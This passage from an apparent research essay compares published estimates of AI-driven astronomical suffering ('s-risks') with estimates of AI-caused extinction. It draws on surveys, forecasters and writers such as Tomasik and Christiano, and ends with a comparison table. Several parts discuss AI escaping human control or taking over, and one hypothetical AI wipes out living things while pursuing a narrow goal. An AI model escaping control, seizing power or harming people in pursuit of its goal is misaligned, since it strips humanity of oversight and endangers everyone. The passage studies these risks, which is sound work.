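The weakest step is from war to astronomical suffering, because the post doesn't explain why 1% to 10% of these situations would end that way. When a reader asked why several powerful AIs would make s-risks more likely, the writer replied that a conflict needs two sides and that humans are too weak to be one of them. This explains why a conflict might require several AIs, but not why it would involve torment.

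The range could also be too low, because it leaves out suffering that a single dominant AI might cause as a side effect of its work.

The writer thinks extinction is arguably "somewhat more likely" than a permanent s-risk, which is close to Daniel's position. The post has no figure for extinction. If extinction has a probability of 10%, the range implies a ratio of s-risk to extinction between 0.01 and 1. Daniel's claim would be clearly true at some of those values and clearly false at others.

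### Estimates about settling space

Tomasik gives a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents, which could imply a much higher ratio. The probability of an s-risk also depends on the chance of settlement and how much suffering increases. If settlement has a 50% chance, and 80% of the increases are large enough to count, the probability of an s-risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%. That is nearly three times a 10% chance of extinction. Not all of this suffering would involve AI, though, because Tomasik also counts the suffering of wild animals that people take to other planets.

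Pablo Stafforini answered the same question from a list of Tomasik's and was puzzled by the 70%. The question was whether human-inspired settlement of space would "cause net suffering". Stafforini first took this to mean more suffering than happiness, and gave it a 1% chance because people strongly prefer happiness and would shape the future accordingly. But he thought Tomasik might mean more suffering than before settlement, and gave that a 99% chance.

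Tomasik had meant the total amount of suffering, and later reworded the question. He put the chance that suffering would outweigh happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them, at slightly under 50%. Stafforini withdrew both of his original figures, and his *My beliefs, updated* gives a 10% chance of net suffering. Their estimates still differed about fivefold after they had clarified the wording.

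They also disagree about AI that escapes human control. In a table of his beliefs on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a 52% chance that AI under human control would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. Stafforini gives only a 5% chance that he would believe this after another ten years of thought. He expects that uncontrolled AI would cause no suffering in most cases, and that people who control AI would fill the future with minds, some of which would suffer.

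If Stafforini is right, an AI that kills everyone is very unlikely to cause an s-risk afterward, and nearly all of the s-risk comes from futures in which people keep control. Tomasik thinks some uncontrolled AIs might cause much more suffering than a human-friendly AI, but others might cause less. An AI that tried to minimize cancer, for example, might eliminate living things and never create more.

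### Arguments without a number

Baumann (2017) argues in *S-risk FAQ* that someone would have to be unusually optimistic to rule out s-risks. He thinks a significant fraction of them may come from routes nobody has foreseen. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* adds that the routes don't all depend on the same assumptions. For instance, industrial animal farming could still expand to a cosmic scale even if digital minds were impossible.

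The essay concludes that nobody can calculate the precise probability, but that it is unreasonable to treat it as negligible. It mentions possible cutoffs for a negligible probability ranging from one in a million to one in a trillion. A 1-in-100,000 chance would be above all of them, but only one ten-thousandth as large as a 10% chance of extinction.

Baumann also sorts possible futures in a grid to illustrate how existential risks and s-risks overlap. He lists "uncontrolled AI" as both, and an empty universe as an existential risk only. He doesn't use the grid to estimate how often uncontrolled AI would lead to astronomical suffering. The grid could suggest a much higher ratio if it were taken to mean that every takeover by uncontrolled AI has that result, since s-risks would then be at least as likely as extinction through takeover.

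A LessWrong user asked for published comparisons in *How likely are "s-risks" (large-scale suffering outcomes) from unaligned AI*. One person replied that there was no consensus, but that many people assume s-risks are very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment. They found that attitude somewhat complacent, and were particularly worried about a sadistic person controlling an obedient AI. The questioner then asked for even a rough order of magnitude, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

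Some people avoid the subject deliberately. Another LessWrong writer divided AI "doom" into seven outcomes and worked through detailed probabilities for parts of the analysis, but refused to analyze torture by AI because they thought spreading such ideas does harm. A reader of the post about "AI hell" said that fear kept them from thinking about s-risks for long. People who consider the probability of s-risks tiny also have little reason to write about them, so we can't infer from the shortage of estimates what most experts think.

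### Estimates of extinction

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

Individual answers varied much more than these medians suggest. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers from experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Freitas-Groff's estimates from reference classes fall well within that range. The participants also answered in percentages, and the public gave far higher estimates in percentages than in odds.

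More recent estimates from people who work on AI safety can be much higher. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Hubinger considered current models low-risk, so the estimate mostly concerns systems that don't exist yet.

At the other extreme, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the risk of extinction from any cause over ten years at about one in ten million. The commenter started from the roughly million-year lifespan of a typical mammal species, then lowered the estimate because humans are more resilient and live all over the world. An s-risk with a probability of 0.1% would be a hundredth as likely as extinction if the chance of extinction is 10%, but ten thousand times as likely if this commenter's figure is right.

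Paul Christiano published separate figures in 2023 for several outcomes that people often confuse. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% for AI systems that people build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and takeover accounts for 11 of those 20 percentage points. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years.

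None of these is an estimate of extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so billions of people could still be alive, but *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists his 20% as a probability of extinction. It also mentions Joe Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% for existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, which includes futures in which people survive without power. Christiano warned readers not to take his figures too precisely, saying he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

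### Questions that combine several outcomes

Many of the best-known surveys group extinction with other terrible outcomes. In fall 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In one question, it asked them for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%.

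Another question was about the same outcomes, but only if they resulted from people being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, although the outcomes can't be more likely to happen in this one way than through AI in any way. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine, as in the experiments on detailed stories.

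AI Impacts also asked how likely the long-run effects of human-level AI were to be "extremely bad", and gave human extinction as an example. The median was again 5%. This category presumably includes futures worse than extinction, so the median estimate for those futures alone should be at most 5%, but the survey result doesn't show how the 5% divides. A researcher who answered 5% might have in mind a 4.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something worse, which makes the worse outcome about 0.02 times as likely as extinction, or 1% and 4%, which makes it 4 times as likely.

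The organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked a similar combined question in February 2026. Attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, were asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also include other causes such as engineered pandemics.

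Attendees disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future without today's humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people could therefore expect the same future but give different estimates of the probability of disempowerment.

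These questions also omit s-risks that arise while people are in charge. If humans kept control of AI and used it to run astronomical numbers of suffering workers, humanity would be neither extinct nor disempowered, so someone who expected that future could truthfully answer 0%.

Extinction may make up most of a combined estimate or very little of it. Christiano's figures imply that most humans die soon in at most about 43% (20 ÷ 46) of the futures he considers ruined. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put the chance of doom at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction makes up at least three quarters of the doom he expects.

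At least 26 of Christiano's 46 percentage points must come from ruined futures in which most people don't die within the ten years. A reader asked him how many of these futures would be dystopias like George Orwell's *1984* and how many would be closer to endless torture, but his published figures don't separate the two. If 1% of these futures contained astronomical suffering, they would add at least 0.26 percentage points to the probability of such suffering, or at least 5.2 points if 20% did.

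In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with nine statements, but did not ask them for probabilities. 57% agreed that some present or future AIs may be "moral patients", whose welfare people should care about. AI safety researchers agreed more strongly than academics, averaging 4.29 on a five-point scale compared with 3.29. The people most worried about catastrophe therefore tend to be the most open to one condition for an s-risk. But agreeing that AIs "may" be moral patients is compatible with almost any probability of astronomical suffering. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part.

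### The estimates side by side

The table gives an implied ratio only where someone compared the two risks or estimated an s-risk directly. In the table, "much less likely" means more than ten times less likely, which is only one reading of the phrase.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, 2017 | AI-related suffering far beyond all suffering on Earth so far | "Not much more unlikely" than AI-caused extinction | Above 0.1 |
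| 80,000 Hours, as of 2025 | Outcomes worse than extinction, from any cause | "Much lower" than extinction | Below 0.1 |
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | The worst s-risks, from any cause | Much less likely than extinction | Below 0.1 |
| *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* | An s-risk, mainly through conflict between AIs | 0.1% to 10% | 0.01 to 1, if extinction is 10% likely |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | S-risks from any cause | Not low enough to neglect | None |
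| Tomasik | More suffering caused than prevented, if people or their descendants settle space | 70% | None |
| Stafforini | Net suffering, if human-inspired settlement of space happens | 10% | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | None |
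| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | None |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in the same period | 46% | None |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | None |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% | None |

Dividing one person's estimate of an s-risk by another's estimate of extinction is an unreliable way to fill the gaps, because the two people may disagree about how powerful AI will become. Dividing the LessWrong writer's range of 0.1% to 10% for s-risks by the AI experts' 3% for extinction gives ratios from 0.03 to 3.3, and dividing it by the superforecasters' 0.38% gives ratios from 0.26 to 26. But superforecasters who doubt that AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone would probably also give s-risks a much lower probability than the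 LessWrong writer did. A ratio of 26 would then reflect that disagreement rather than anyone's view of how the two risks compare.

The two judgments of "much less likely" don't have this problem, because each comes from a source that considered both risks. They are modest evidence against Daniel's claim if it refers only to outcomes worse than extinction or to the worst s-risks. They aren't fully independent, because the 80,000 Hours page recommends Daniel's talk and works by Baumann and Tomasik, and cites DiGiovanni on a related question. Neither judgment rests on a published calculation.

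For s-risks in Daniel's original, broader sense, the evidence is even weaker and points slightly the other way. Tomasik's 70% and Stafforini's withdrawn 99% both suggest that a very large future could easily contain more suffering than Earth has so far, even if most of its inhabitants were happy. But both estimates are conditional on people or their descendants settling space, and neither is an estimate of AI-related s-risk.

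Researchers could get better evidence by asking the same people about both outcomes. The questions would need to specify AI as the cause, define how much suffering counts, and set no time limit on either outcome. Researchers should also ask how likely astronomical suffering is if AI kills everyone. Such a survey might measure the ratio of the two probabilities better than either probability itself, because the switch from percentages to odds barely changed the ratio between the public's two extinction estimates.
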